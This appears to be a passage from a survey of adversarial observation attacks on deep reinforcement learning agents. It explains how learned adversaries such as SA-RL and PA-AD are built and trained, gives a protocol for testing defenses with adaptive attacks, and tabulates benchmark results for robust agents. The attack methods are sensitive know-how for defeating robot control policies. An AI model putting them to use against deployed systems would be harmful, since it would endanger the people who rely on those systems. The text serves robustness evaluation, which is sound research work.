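Robust Sarsa accounts for future reward, but its critic is trained on undisturbed episodes, so it values an action as though the attack ended right after it. To plan for a continuing attack, the attacker needs the result that ATLA's adversary relies on. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the victim's policy π stays fixed and depends only on the current observation, finding the strongest adversary is the same problem as finding the best policy in an ordinary MDP. That MDP has the following parts.

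- Its states are the true states s of the environment.
- Its actions are the false observations ŝ in B(s).
- Its transition probabilities are p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a).
- Its reward is −r whenever the victim earns r.

The formula for p̂ treats the victim as part of the environment. When the adversary shows the victim ŝ, the victim draws an action from π(· | ŝ), and the environment then moves from s under that action. For the adversary, these two steps are a single random event that follows its choice of ŝ. The proof also assigns a very large penalty to any observation outside B(s), so the adversary's best policy never chooses one.

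In the three-state example, the best ordinary policy moves on when it sees state 1 and stays when it sees state 2 or 3. When the true state is 2, an adversary that shows the victim state 2 gets a reward of −1, because the victim stays and earns a point. If the adversary shows state 1 instead, the victim moves to state 3 and earns nothing, so the adversary gets 0. The adversary has a similar choice in the other two states. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an adversary that never interferes gets a total reward of −100, and the best adversary gets 0.

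Standard facts about MDPs now apply to the attacker's problem. With finitely many states and actions, there is an adversary that is strongest from every starting state and needs neither randomness nor memory. The agent in an SA-MDP has no such guarantee, as the same example showed. Attacking a fixed agent is therefore simpler than defending against an attacker that can adapt.

### The training loop

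When the states fit in a table, the attacker can solve this MDP exactly with the recursion for worst-case return. For HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues use PPO to train a network ν as the adversary.

1. The network receives the true state s and draws a perturbation Δ, which has one number for each of the 17 readings.
2. The program clips s + Δ so that no reading differs from the true one by more than ε. The result is ŝ.
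3. The victim acts on ŝ, and the environment pays r and moves to s′.
4. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s′.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO updates ν so that perturbations with better outcomes for the adversary become more likely. The loop then starts again with the same victim.

PPO differentiates only the adversary's network. It estimates which perturbations worked from the rewards that followed, just as an ordinary agent learns to walk without differentiating the physics simulator. The victim is part of the adversary's environment, so PPO doesn't use the victim's gradients, and a defense that only makes those gradients uninformative won't block the attack.

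To learn an attack, the attacker has to see the true state and the reward, alter every observation, and repeat this over many episodes while the victim stays the same. Engineers testing their own agent can easily arrange this. An outsider attacking a deployed robot might get only a few attempts, in which case a MAD attack using stolen weights might be the bigger threat.

Later papers call this attack SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues call it the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks, because the guarantee holds only for an exact solution. A trained network approximates the best adversary from limited experience, and PPO can settle on an attack that no small change improves even though a very different one would do more harm. The theorem also assumes a victim without memory. When the victim has an LSTM, its hidden memory affects its next action, so an adversary that sees only the current state lacks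 some of the information it needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the adversary an LSTM as well when attacking those victims.

### Why one attack stops the agent and another reverses it

Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the HalfCheetah and Ant agents stop moving and collect less than a tenth of their nominal return. Under the SA-RL attack, they move backwards. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for the forces used, so standing still gives a return near zero and moving backwards gives a negative one.

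The cause is probably how each attack measures harm. MAD measures only how much the action changes, and large changes at every step disrupt a gait without producing another one. Robust Sarsa measures the return the agent would lose if it made one bad move and was not attacked again. Under that assumption, an agent at a standstill would soon be running again whatever it did in the current step. The critic's estimates for different actions are then nearly equal, so they barely help the attacker choose which action to induce.

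Moving backwards takes a coordinated series of leg movements, and each helps the attacker only if the next one follows. Suppose an agent would score 100 points if it were not attacked. Perturbation X alone would lower its score by 3 points, and perturbation Y alone would lower it by 1. However, Y leaves the agent next to a trap, where a second perturbation would remove another 50 points. After X, a second perturbation can remove at most 3 more. Robust Sarsa chooses X because its critic estimates the score as if no more perturbations will follow, and the agent finishes with 94. An adversary trained on whole attacked episodes can learn to choose Y, which leaves the agent with 49.

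In MDP terms, Robust Sarsa is one round of policy iteration for the adversary. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to the action that looks best under that estimate. If the adversary starts by doing nothing, the estimate is the undisturbed Q that Robust Sarsa learns, and switching to the most harmful observation gives the Robust Sarsa attack. With an exact critic and an exact search, this attack is at least as harmful as doing nothing, but it may not be the most harmful attack possible. SA-RL keeps improving because it measures returns while its own attack is running.

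The advantage of planning varies by task. On Hopper, the vanilla agent scored 794 points under Robust Sarsa and 636 under SA-RL, a much smaller gap than on HalfCheetah. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the attacker can't exploit a long stretch of backward motion.

### PA-AD

SA-RL has to learn a separate change for every number in the observation. An Atari observation contains 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 pixel values, while the joystick allows at most 18 actions. Since false observations do harm only through the actions they cause, an attacker can learn which wrong action to cause and use an ordinary gradient search to look for pixel changes that cause it. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that works this way, called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director).

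1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, receives the true state and names a target. Against a DQN the target is one of the game's actions, and against a MuJoCo agent it is a set of joint forces.
2. The actor, a gradient search that uses the victim's weights, looks within the budget for the false observation that brings the victim's action closest to the target.
3. The victim acts on that observation, and the director receives the negated reward.

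In principle, this does not weaken the attack against a victim that always takes its top action. If some permitted observation triggers action a, the director can choose a as the target, and a perfect actor will find an observation that triggers it. The director can therefore cause any action that an attacker could, so the best director is as harmful as the best adversary of any kind.

When a victim draws its actions at random, the attacker changes their probabilities. The director names a direction, such as "less of action 1, more of action 2", and the actor pushes the probabilities as far that way as the budget allows. Suppose action 1 is worth 10 points to the victim and action 2 is worth 4, and the victim picks action 1 with probability 0.9, for an average of 9.4. If the attacker can lower that probability to 0.3, the average falls to 5.8, and stopping anywhere in between does less harm.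 Sun and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities in one state move along a straight line, the victim's return keeps rising, keeps falling or stays the same. Some strongest attack therefore always lies at the edge of what the budget permits, and the director only has to find the right direction for each state.

In practice, actors and directors fall short of this theory. The actor usually takes a single step of the fast gradient sign method, and for victims with stochastic policies it maximizes a weighted sum of distance and direction instead of solving the exact problem. Sun and colleagues argue that such shortcuts matter less than the difficulty of searching a huge space of perturbations, and their results mostly support this. They attacked the same four MuJoCo agents as Zhang and colleagues did in 2021, with the same budgets.

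| Task | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL on three of the four tasks. HalfCheetah was the exception, despite the abstract's claim that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks. The largest gain came on Ant, where SA-RL has to choose 111 numbers at each step and PA-AD's director chooses 8. How many numbers each attack chooses can't be the whole explanation, because Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have 17 readings and 6 joint forces, yet PA-AD did more damage on Walker2d and SA-RL did more on HalfCheetah.

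The table also shows that neither attack reliably finds the worst case. Both are optimal in theory, so their returns would match if training had fully succeeded. On Ant, with the same budget, PA-AD pushed the agent's return about 1,700 points lower than SA-RL did. Before PA-AD, SA-RL's result of −872 was the best available estimate of that agent's worst-case return.

The difference is much larger on Atari. Sun and colleagues trained both adversaries for the same number of steps against vanilla DQN agents and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The fourth column gives results for the most damaging of four attacks that treat each step separately.

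| Game | ε | No attack | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

SA-RL did about as much damage here as random noise, though it might have learned a useful attack with more training. A tester who relied on it would have called the Pong agent robust, but PA-AD made that agent lose every point within the same perturbation budget, about a twentieth of the usual 1/255. On Seaquest, PA-AD barely improved on an attack that does no planning.

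PA-AD needs the victim's weights to make its search smaller. Sun and colleagues recommend it when the attacker can read those weights, as developers can with their own agents, and recommend SA-RL when the attacker can't and the observation is small.

### What limits a learned attack

A learned adversary is as hard to train as any other reinforcement learning agent, so Zhang and colleagues searched for strong settings separately for each victim. They varied the learning rates of the adversary's two networks from about 0.3 to 3 times a reference value, trained with and without gradually reducing those rates, and tried two sizes of exploration bonus. This produced 100 to 200 adversaries per victim, and they reported the victim's lowest return against any of them. The −660 on HalfCheetah came from such a search, and a single adversary with default settings might have made the agent look much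 stronger.

The search takes a lot of computation. Testing one agent with 150 adversaries would take 300 million steps if each adversary trained for 2 million, as long as the HalfCheetah agent itself. Testing 21 copies of the agent, to allow for luck in training, would take 6.3 billion. Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD converges faster than SA-RL, takes less running time and depends less on its settings. These advantages may matter more to testers than the lower scores it forces on agents.

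Picking the lowest of many results also makes an attack look slightly stronger than it is. Suppose 150 adversaries all hold an agent to a true average of 1,000 points, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes. Averages over 50 episodes then have a standard deviation of about 71 points, and the lowest of the 150 will be around 810. Testers can remove this error with little extra computation by running the selected adversary again on new episodes, but they have no such fix for the opposite error, missing a stronger attack.

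Large observations remain the hardest case for attackers without the victim's weights. Russo and Proutiere compressed images into a few features before training an adversary, but Sun and colleagues object that choosing the features takes expert knowledge that is often unavailable. Attackers who have the weights can shrink the search in ways other than PA-AD's. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) train a network that only marks which readings matter in the current state. A gradient then determines whether each reading moves up or down. Marked readings move by βε and the others by (1 − β)ε.

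They report that this attack, AGMR, lowers return more than earlier ones, but its design wastes part of the budget. Their formula for β passes a number between 0 and 1 through a sigmoid, which keeps β between 0.5 and about 0.73, so no reading moves by more than about 73% of ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget, moving one reading less doesn't allow another to move more, so the unused part is lost. As in MAD, the gradient also points toward the largest change of action, and the network can't reverse that direction. If it could be trained, an adversary free to choose every reading could copy anything AGMR does and might find a more damaging attack.

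## How to test a defense with attacks made for it

Researchers designed PA-AD, SA-RL and Robust Sarsa to attack ordinary agents, so a defense may stop all three and still be easy to defeat with another attack. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, which the tester designs or retrains with knowledge of the defense. Researchers in image classification adopted adaptive attacks earlier, and their tests often went wrong.

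Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all thirteen, reducing accuracy under attack well below the published figures, though not always to zero. The inventors of almost all these defenses had already run attacks they called adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues chose each defense to illustrate a different idea, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defenses in general, but they chose before knowing which attacks would work.

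### What went wrong with the image tests

Some attacks stopped too early. One defense, which combined several networks, kept 48% accuracy in its inventors' tests, which used ten gradient steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three restarts from different random points cut it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, cut it to 0%.

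Other attacks optimized the wrong objective. One defense had a separate detector for each class of image, and an image passed if the detector for its predicted class accepted it. The inventors' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, which used up the perturbation budget on detectors that didn't affect the result. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time and fooled only its detector, and accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

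Randomness also hid weaknesses in a defense called ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. An attack that computed each gradient step from one random deletion left the model with 35% accuracy. Averaging the gradient over 40 deletions at every step lowered that to 15%.

Training against a weak attack can also make a network less robust. ME-Net combined with adversarial training had 32% accuracy under the averaged attack, while the same network had more than 40% with adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was probably too weak to produce the images the network was most likely to misclassify.

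These better attacks used only known techniques, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the choice among them. Shared libraries such as *RoAd-RL* (2026), which combines attacks and defenses for reinforcement learning in a single test pipeline, make it easier to run the same attacks on every agent, but someone still has to work out which attack to use against a new defense.

### Policies with memory

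A simple policy with memory averages its last three observations. Suppose a car brakes when the average measured gap to the car in front drops below 10 meters, and an attacker can change each reading by up to ε = 3 meters. Changing one reading shifts the average by at most ε/3, or 1 meter. But the limit applies to each reading separately, so the attacker can add 3 meters to three readings in a row and shift the average by the full 3 meters.

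A fixed weighted average whose weights are positive and add up to 1 does not lower the largest possible shift, because a constant error passes through unchanged. Averaging only makes the attacker take longer to reach the full shift. An attack that picks a new direction at every step could miss this. If it added 3 meters, subtracted 3 and added 3 again, the average would shift by only 1 meter, and a tester might wrongly conclude that averaging had removed two-thirds of the threat. Averaging also delays the agent. If the gap is closing by 2 meters per step, the averaged gap is 2 meters too large even without an attack.

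Recurrent networks store the past in a less obvious form, but the attacker's problem is similar. The attacker faces an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair (s, h), where s is the true state and h is the victim's memory before its next observation, because s, h and the false observation together determine the probabilities of the next pair. An attacker who can read h needs no memory of its own, but one who can't must estimate h from what it has already shown the victim, which is why SA-RL needs a recurrent adversary against LSTM agents. Gradient attacks should differentiate through the memory update, so that they include a false observation's effect on later actions as well as on the current one.

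Attackers may also need memory because they see only part of the scene. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders in StarCraft II battles to make other agents lose without tampering with those agents' observations. An LSTM estimated the bystanders' reward from a sequence of partial views. On one map, this attack lowered the victims' win rate by 80%, compared with 20% for one using a conventional reward model.

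### Randomized policies

Some defenses add random noise to each observation before the policy acts on it. An attacker who computes a gradient from a single noise draw may find a perturbation that works only for that draw. The remedy, known as expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over n draws:

∇ₓ E[f(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ is the policy's output, or the attacker's measure of harm, under the i-th draw. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses 128 draws. For agents that see several frames at once, the attack also includes the noise that the agent actually added to earlier frames. The attacker may therefore know past noise but not the next draw, an assumption that belongs in the threat model.

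Even so, the attack did far less damage than the paper's certificate allowed. One possible reason is that a smoothed classifier averages its output over many draws, while a smoothed agent acts on one, so the attacker can't control exactly what the agent will do. The attack may also have been weak, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

*Breaking the Barrier* (2024) compares adapted and ordinary attacks on agents of this kind and finds a significant difference for DQN but not for PPO. In image classification, Tramèr and colleagues treat the lack of a difference as a warning that the adapted attack is poor. The PPO result could be harmless, though, if the noise barely changes the gradient. A learned adversary is a useful second test because it learns from the rewards of many episodes and so averages over the noise automatically.

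### Filters and detectors

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) divides defenses into robust training and robust inference. Robust inference protects a trained policy with input filters or ensembles. When the defense is a filter, testers can easily make the mistake of attacking the policy without it.

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, tested a filter on a DQN that drives on a simulated highway. The filter averages three corrected versions of each observation: one with added random noise, one from an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct normal observations), and one that keeps only the main patterns found in normal data. The fast gradient sign method cut the unfiltered agent's reward from 30.63 to 5.87. With the filter, the agent earned 18.38, and its collision rate fell from 0.50 to 0.09.

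But the attack computed its gradient on the policy without the filter. If F is the filter, an adaptive attack would search for the perturbation δ that does the most harm through π(F(s + δ)). All three corrections allow this, since an attacker can differentiate the autoencoder and the projection onto the main patterns and can average over the noise. The experiment shows only that the filter weakens an attack made for a different system. (The result tables also give no reward for the filtered agent without an attack, so the filter's effect on nominal return is unknown.)

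Detectors that compare observations over time should also be tested with attacks made for them. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied protects speech recognition by transcribing part of a recording and checking that this partial transcript matches the start of the full one. Their attack made several partial transcripts agree with the false full transcript. It needed a median distortion of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector.

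If an agent has a detector, the test should also cover what the agent does after an alarm. If an alarm stops the robot, an attacker could trigger false alarms on purpose, without having to evade the detector. The tester should therefore train the adversary against the policy, the detector and the emergency response together, with the goal of lowering the return of the whole system.

### Retrained agents

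Robust training changes the policy's weights, so an adversary trained against the old policy may not exploit the new one's weaknesses. The tester has to train a new adversary and probably choose new settings for it.

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defenses. The 5% of combinations that did the most damage overlapped little from one defense to another. Attack settings tuned against one defense can therefore make another look more robust than it is.

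Agents trained against a learned adversary also need to be tested against a new one, because training against one sequence of adversaries may not prepare them for another. On HalfCheetah, the ATLA agent in the same study scored 5,401 points undisturbed but only 343 against a newly trained SA-RL attacker.

Programming errors can also weaken the attack used in training. Andam and colleagues found a mistake in the original SA code for SGLD, the noisy gradient search. When training starts, the budget is tiny and the faulty search adds almost no noise, so it can stay at its starting point. Later projects built on this code and inherited the error.

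### Checks that expose a weak attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a list of checks for image classifiers. Most of them carry over to agents, with some changes.

- **Return should fall as the budget grows.** Every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so the worst-case return can't rise. If an attacked return rises by more than sampling error, the attack at the larger budget is missing something. A flat curve is harder to interpret. Andam and colleagues attacked a RADIAL agent on HalfCheetah with Robust Sarsa and measured 4,035, 4,036 and 4,028 points at budgets of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.15. The agent may be robust throughout this range, or the attack may not work on it. Larger budgets would help tell which.
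- **An unlimited budget should ruin the agent.** For a classifier, this means accuracy falls to zero. An agent that ignores its observations keeps its return whatever the attacker shows it, so agents need a different standard. With no limit, the attacker could show the same frame forever. A tester can measure the return with a frozen observation, and an attack with an unlimited budget should do at least as much damage.
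- **A learned attack should beat random noise.** It should also do at least as well as simpler attacks with the same access. In *Breaking the Barrier*, a smoothed PPO agent on Humanoid earned 6,956 points undisturbed, 6,336 under maximal action difference and 6,785 under the supposedly optimal learned attack. PA-AD reduced it to 265, so the optimal attack had come nowhere near the optimum.
- **Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks.** Gradients give an attacker extra information, so an attack that uses them should do better. If it does worse, the defense may be hiding useful gradients without removing the weakness, as *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) explains. A gradient attack can also fail on an ordinary network. The gradient-free attack that Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals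 overestimation of robustness*, developed for image classifiers matched or beat standard gradient attacks.

The comparison in the last check must use the same objective for both attacks. SA-RL's usual advantage over maximal action difference comes from planning ahead, so it isn't evidence of hidden gradients. A cleaner test would compare a gradient search with a random search on the same objective, such as changing the current action as much as possible. Passing all four checks wouldn't prove that an agent is robust, since an attack can produce plausible results at every budget and still miss the worst perturbation.

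### Reporting the lowest of many scores

After training many attackers, the tester usually reports the agent's lowest return against any of them. This is sensible because a real attacker would use the best attack available. Andam and colleagues give an example in which the mean and median over attackers both favor an agent that a few attackers defeat completely.

Trying more attackers can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose 2% of attacker settings expose an agent's weakness. A tester who tries random settings has about a 45% chance of including at least one of them in 30 tries and about a 99% chance in 216. Published work has used both numbers of attackers.

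Searching harder for attacks on one agent than on another can also make identical agents score differently. Suppose attackers leave each agent with 2,000 points on average, and their results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400. The lowest of 30 results will be about 1,180 on average and the lowest of 216 about 890, so the agent that faced fewer attackers will look almost 300 points better.

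Every defense in a comparison needs to face the same number of attackers, tuned with the same effort. The attack settings can differ between defenses, but the search should cover enough of them to include strong ones for each. Andam and colleagues compared random searches of 7 to 56 settings with a grid of 432 for the Robust Sarsa attack. No random search found a stronger attack than the grid did, but larger searches came closer. In their work on regularization, they report that the full grid took about 172 CPU-hours per method and task, so 56 settings would take roughly 22 if each took the same time. A search of that size could be enough for early development, but not for a final claim.

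They also use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the most damaging fraction α of attackers. CVaR depends less on a single result than the minimum does, but adding weak attackers can raise it. Suppose 20 of 400 attackers reduce an agent's return to 500 points and the rest leave it at 3,000. At α = 5%, the CVaR is 500. If the tester adds 400 more attackers that leave the return at 3,000, the worst 5% includes 20 weak attackers and the CVaR rises to 1,750, while the minimum stays at 500.

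The lowest score may partly reflect unlucky episodes, so the tester should rerun the winning attacker on new ones. If the score is low because the attacker happened to train unusually well, it needs no correction, because that attacker is still a real one. Andam and colleagues don't describe such a rerun, but they tested each attacker on 1,000 episodes, which keeps the error small.

Their choice of average matters more. They report the interquartile mean, which discards the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of the episodes. If an attack makes a robot score 0 in 200 of 1,000 episodes and 4,000 in the rest, the ordinary mean is 3,200, but the interquartile mean is 4,000 because all 200 failures are in the discarded lowest quarter.

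Reporting the best of several agents inflates return under attack, just as it inflates nominal return. Andam and colleagues ran the full set of attackers on several candidate agents for each method and reported the agent that did best under attack. Testing the chosen agent with new attackers, trained after the choice, would correct this inflation.

### A short protocol

1. Write down the threat model, including the budget and what the attacker knows about the policy's weights, memory, filters and past random draws.
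2. Fix the complete defended agent, including any filter, detector and emergency response, and measure its nominal return.
3. Build at least one gradient attack that differentiates through the complete agent and one learned attack that can account for its memory.
4. Run the four checks at several budgets, from zero up to one large enough to ruin the agent. Repair any attack that fails before using its scores.
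5. Tune the attackers separately for each defense, with equal effort, and keep searching until more attackers stop lowering the return.
6. Choose the agent to report, then train new attackers against it.
7. Run the strongest attacker again on new episodes. Report the ordinary mean with its standard error, the number of attackers and the settings searched.

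## What happened when defenses met stronger attacks

Researchers published the first robust agents before learned adversaries were available for testing. As stronger attacks appeared, researchers tried them on the earlier agents, mostly on the same MuJoCo tasks and with the same budgets. Some agents kept nearly all of their return, while others were hardly better protected than vanilla PPO.

### The learned adversary

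Naive adversarial training was the first defense to fail. It gave no reliable protection in 2020, once the Robust Sarsa and maximal action difference (MAD) attacks existed, and the 2021 results of Zhang and colleagues suggest why. Their HalfCheetah agent was trained against the critic attack and earned 5,440 points under it, slightly more than the 5,241 it earned undisturbed. Under MAD it earned 1,773, while a vanilla agent earned 1,836. The training raised the return under MAD by at most 58 points on any task. It raised the return under Robust Sarsa by 377 to 1,113 points, but under SA-RL, the learned adversary, these agents earned less than the vanilla ones on Hopper and Walker2d.

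The table gives each agent's lowest average return under the six attacks of 2021, from random noise to SA-RL.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Vanilla PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| Adversarial training, critic attack | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
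| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

SA-PPO lost return to SA-RL too, but much less. On Walker2d, Robust Sarsa had left it with 3,808 points and SA-RL left it with 2,908. On Ant its return fell from 3,412 to 2,511. It still beat vanilla PPO by 440 points on Hopper and by at least 1,800 on the other tasks. (The 2,908 on Walker2d may be too high. Zhang and colleagues had already pushed what seems to be the same agent down to 2,076 points in 2020, so their 2021 attackers may have missed a weakness.)

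Memory alone did not protect any of the agents, as the second row shows. ATLA's best agents combined an LSTM, a learned adversary and the SA penalty. The penalty made a large difference on Ant and almost none on Walker2d. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa did more damage to these agents than SA-RL, the kind of adversary they had trained with, which suggests some specialization.

### PA-AD against defended agents

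Sun and colleagues ran PA-AD on SA-PPO and on the strongest ATLA agents at the same budgets. The returns they report under the other attacks exactly match the earlier ones, so they appear to have used the same agents. They also trained new agents with PA-ATLA, which works like ATLA but uses a PA-AD attacker in training. The table gives the average returns under PA-AD only.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
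|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 2,521 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 |

On Walker2d, the two older defenses, SA-PPO and ATLA, lost most of their advantage over the vanilla agent under PA-AD. SA-PPO's lead in lowest return fell from 1,822 points to 238, and ATLA's fell from 2,153 to 420. On HalfCheetah, both kept leads of about 2,500 points. Ant is harder to judge because PA-AD also greatly reduced the vanilla agent's return. The ATLA agent earned 220 points, which means it had almost stopped doing its task, but it still scored 2,800 points more than vanilla PPO.

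PA-ATLA beat ATLA on all four tasks under PA-AD, the kind of attack PA-ATLA had trained against. ATLA beat PA-ATLA on all four under SA-RL, the kind ATLA had trained against, by 71 to 243 points. Part of PA-ATLA's lead under PA-AD may therefore come from the match between training and test. Still, PA-ATLA's lowest return over all attacks was higher than ATLA's on every task. On Hopper, that lowest return was 1,529 points, under SA-RL. PA-ATLA also gave up little nominal return, scoring 9% above vanilla PPO on Hopper and 4% to 12% below it on the other tasks.

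Sun and colleagues rank agents by average return over five attacks, including random noise. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average than ATLA (3,259 versus 3,178), even though its lowest return is below ATLA's.

### WocaR-RL's original claims

In 2022 Liang and colleagues claimed that an agent could withstand PA-AD without training against an adversary. They report that their agent, WocaR-PPO, earned 20% more return than PA-ATLA on Walker2d under the strongest attack, with about half as many training samples. If their PA-ATLA agent earned the published return of 2,248, WocaR-PPO earned about 2,700. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-PPO's lowest return was 4,269, compared with the 3,840 published for PA-ATLA.

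They also compared how the Walker2d agents moved. The PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which they saw as a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker, while the WocaR-PPO agent lowered its body. On Hopper, they removed WocaR-PPO's SA-style penalty and report that it still performed better than ATLA-type agents, a claim that became important when others retrained the method.

On Atari, they attacked DQN agents with a budget of 3/255, three times the usual one. The table gives average returns for two of the four games.

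| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, PGD | Pong, PA-AD | BankHeist, no attack | BankHeist, PGD | BankHeist, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −19.0 | 1,308 | 0 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 13.2 | 1,178 | 1,176 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

On BankHeist, PGD barely lowered the scores of the three robust agents, but the stronger PA-AD attack cut WocaR-DQN's score by 38%, RADIAL-DQN's by 57% and SA-DQN's by 61%. All three still scored several times as much as the vanilla agent.

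These PA-AD attackers were probably not close to the worst case. Against the vanilla DQN, they did less damage than PGD on all four games. Sun and colleagues had trained a PA-AD attacker that made a vanilla Pong agent lose every point with about a sixtieth of the budget. A better-trained attacker could therefore lower the robust agents' scores further.

### The September 2026 re-evaluation

Andam and colleagues retrained SA, RADIAL and WocaR-RL and compared them with their own RaC methods, which learn the weight on robustness during training. Every agent had the same small network, no memory and 2 million training steps. Each then faced 2,328 attackers: 432 for Robust Sarsa, 600 for SA-RL and 1,296 for PA-AD. They count 30, 50 or 216 attackers in earlier work. (The search grids in their appendix hold 776 settings, so the total seems to come from three random seeds per setting.)

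One sweep took 1,382 CPU-hours, including 935 for PA-AD. The 24 sweeps, covering eight methods on three tasks, took 33,168 CPU-hours, or almost four years on a single CPU. This total excludes training the agents and running the extra attacks used to select them.

In the table, "WocaR-RL" means the worst-attack critic's loss without the SA penalty. Attacked returns are interquartile means over 1,000 episodes.

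| Task and agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15** | | | | |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 | 4,397 | 4,469 | 4,458 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 4,670 | 4,698 | 4,872 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 4,620 | 4,780 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |
| SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
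| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 |
| **Hopper, ε = 0.075** | | | | |
| WocaR-RL | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 3,147 | 1,151 | 1,280 | 1,218 |
| RaC-Mono | 2,782 | 1,157 | 1,217 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 | 859 | 888 | 937 |
| RADIAL + SA | 2,877 | 1,057 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 |
| SA | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| RaC-SA | 2,276 | 1,227 | 1,074 | 1,112 |
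| **Walker2d, ε = 0.05** | | | | |
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,800 | 4,444 | 4,470 | 4,466 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
| RADIAL | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| RADIAL + SA | 4,588 | 4,134 | 4,118 | 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |
| SA | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| RaC-SA | 5,763 | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,339 |

Without the SA penalty, WocaR-RL offers almost no protection on HalfCheetah or Walker2d. SA alone falls from 6,129 points to 401 on Walker2d but keeps 3,796 on HalfCheetah. Adding SA to WocaR-RL or RADIAL raised the return in all 18 comparisons (two methods, three tasks and three attacks). The effect is most surprising on Walker2d, where WocaR-RL, RADIAL and SA each fail alone, but WocaR-RL with SA keeps 4,444 points and RADIAL with SA keeps 3,977. The penalties may complement each other there, or the single agent reported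 for each method may have been unusually good or bad.

Learning the weight helped less consistently. The fair comparison for RaC-Radial is RADIAL with SA, because both contain the same two terms. RaC-Radial's lowest return is 667 points higher on Walker2d and 434 higher on Hopper, but 886 lower on HalfCheetah. RaC-SA beats SA by 3,465 points on Walker2d and 1,006 on HalfCheetah, but scores 55 lower on Hopper. RaC-Mono is close to WocaR-RL with SA on Hopper, slightly better on HalfCheetah and 2,841 points worse on Walker2d.

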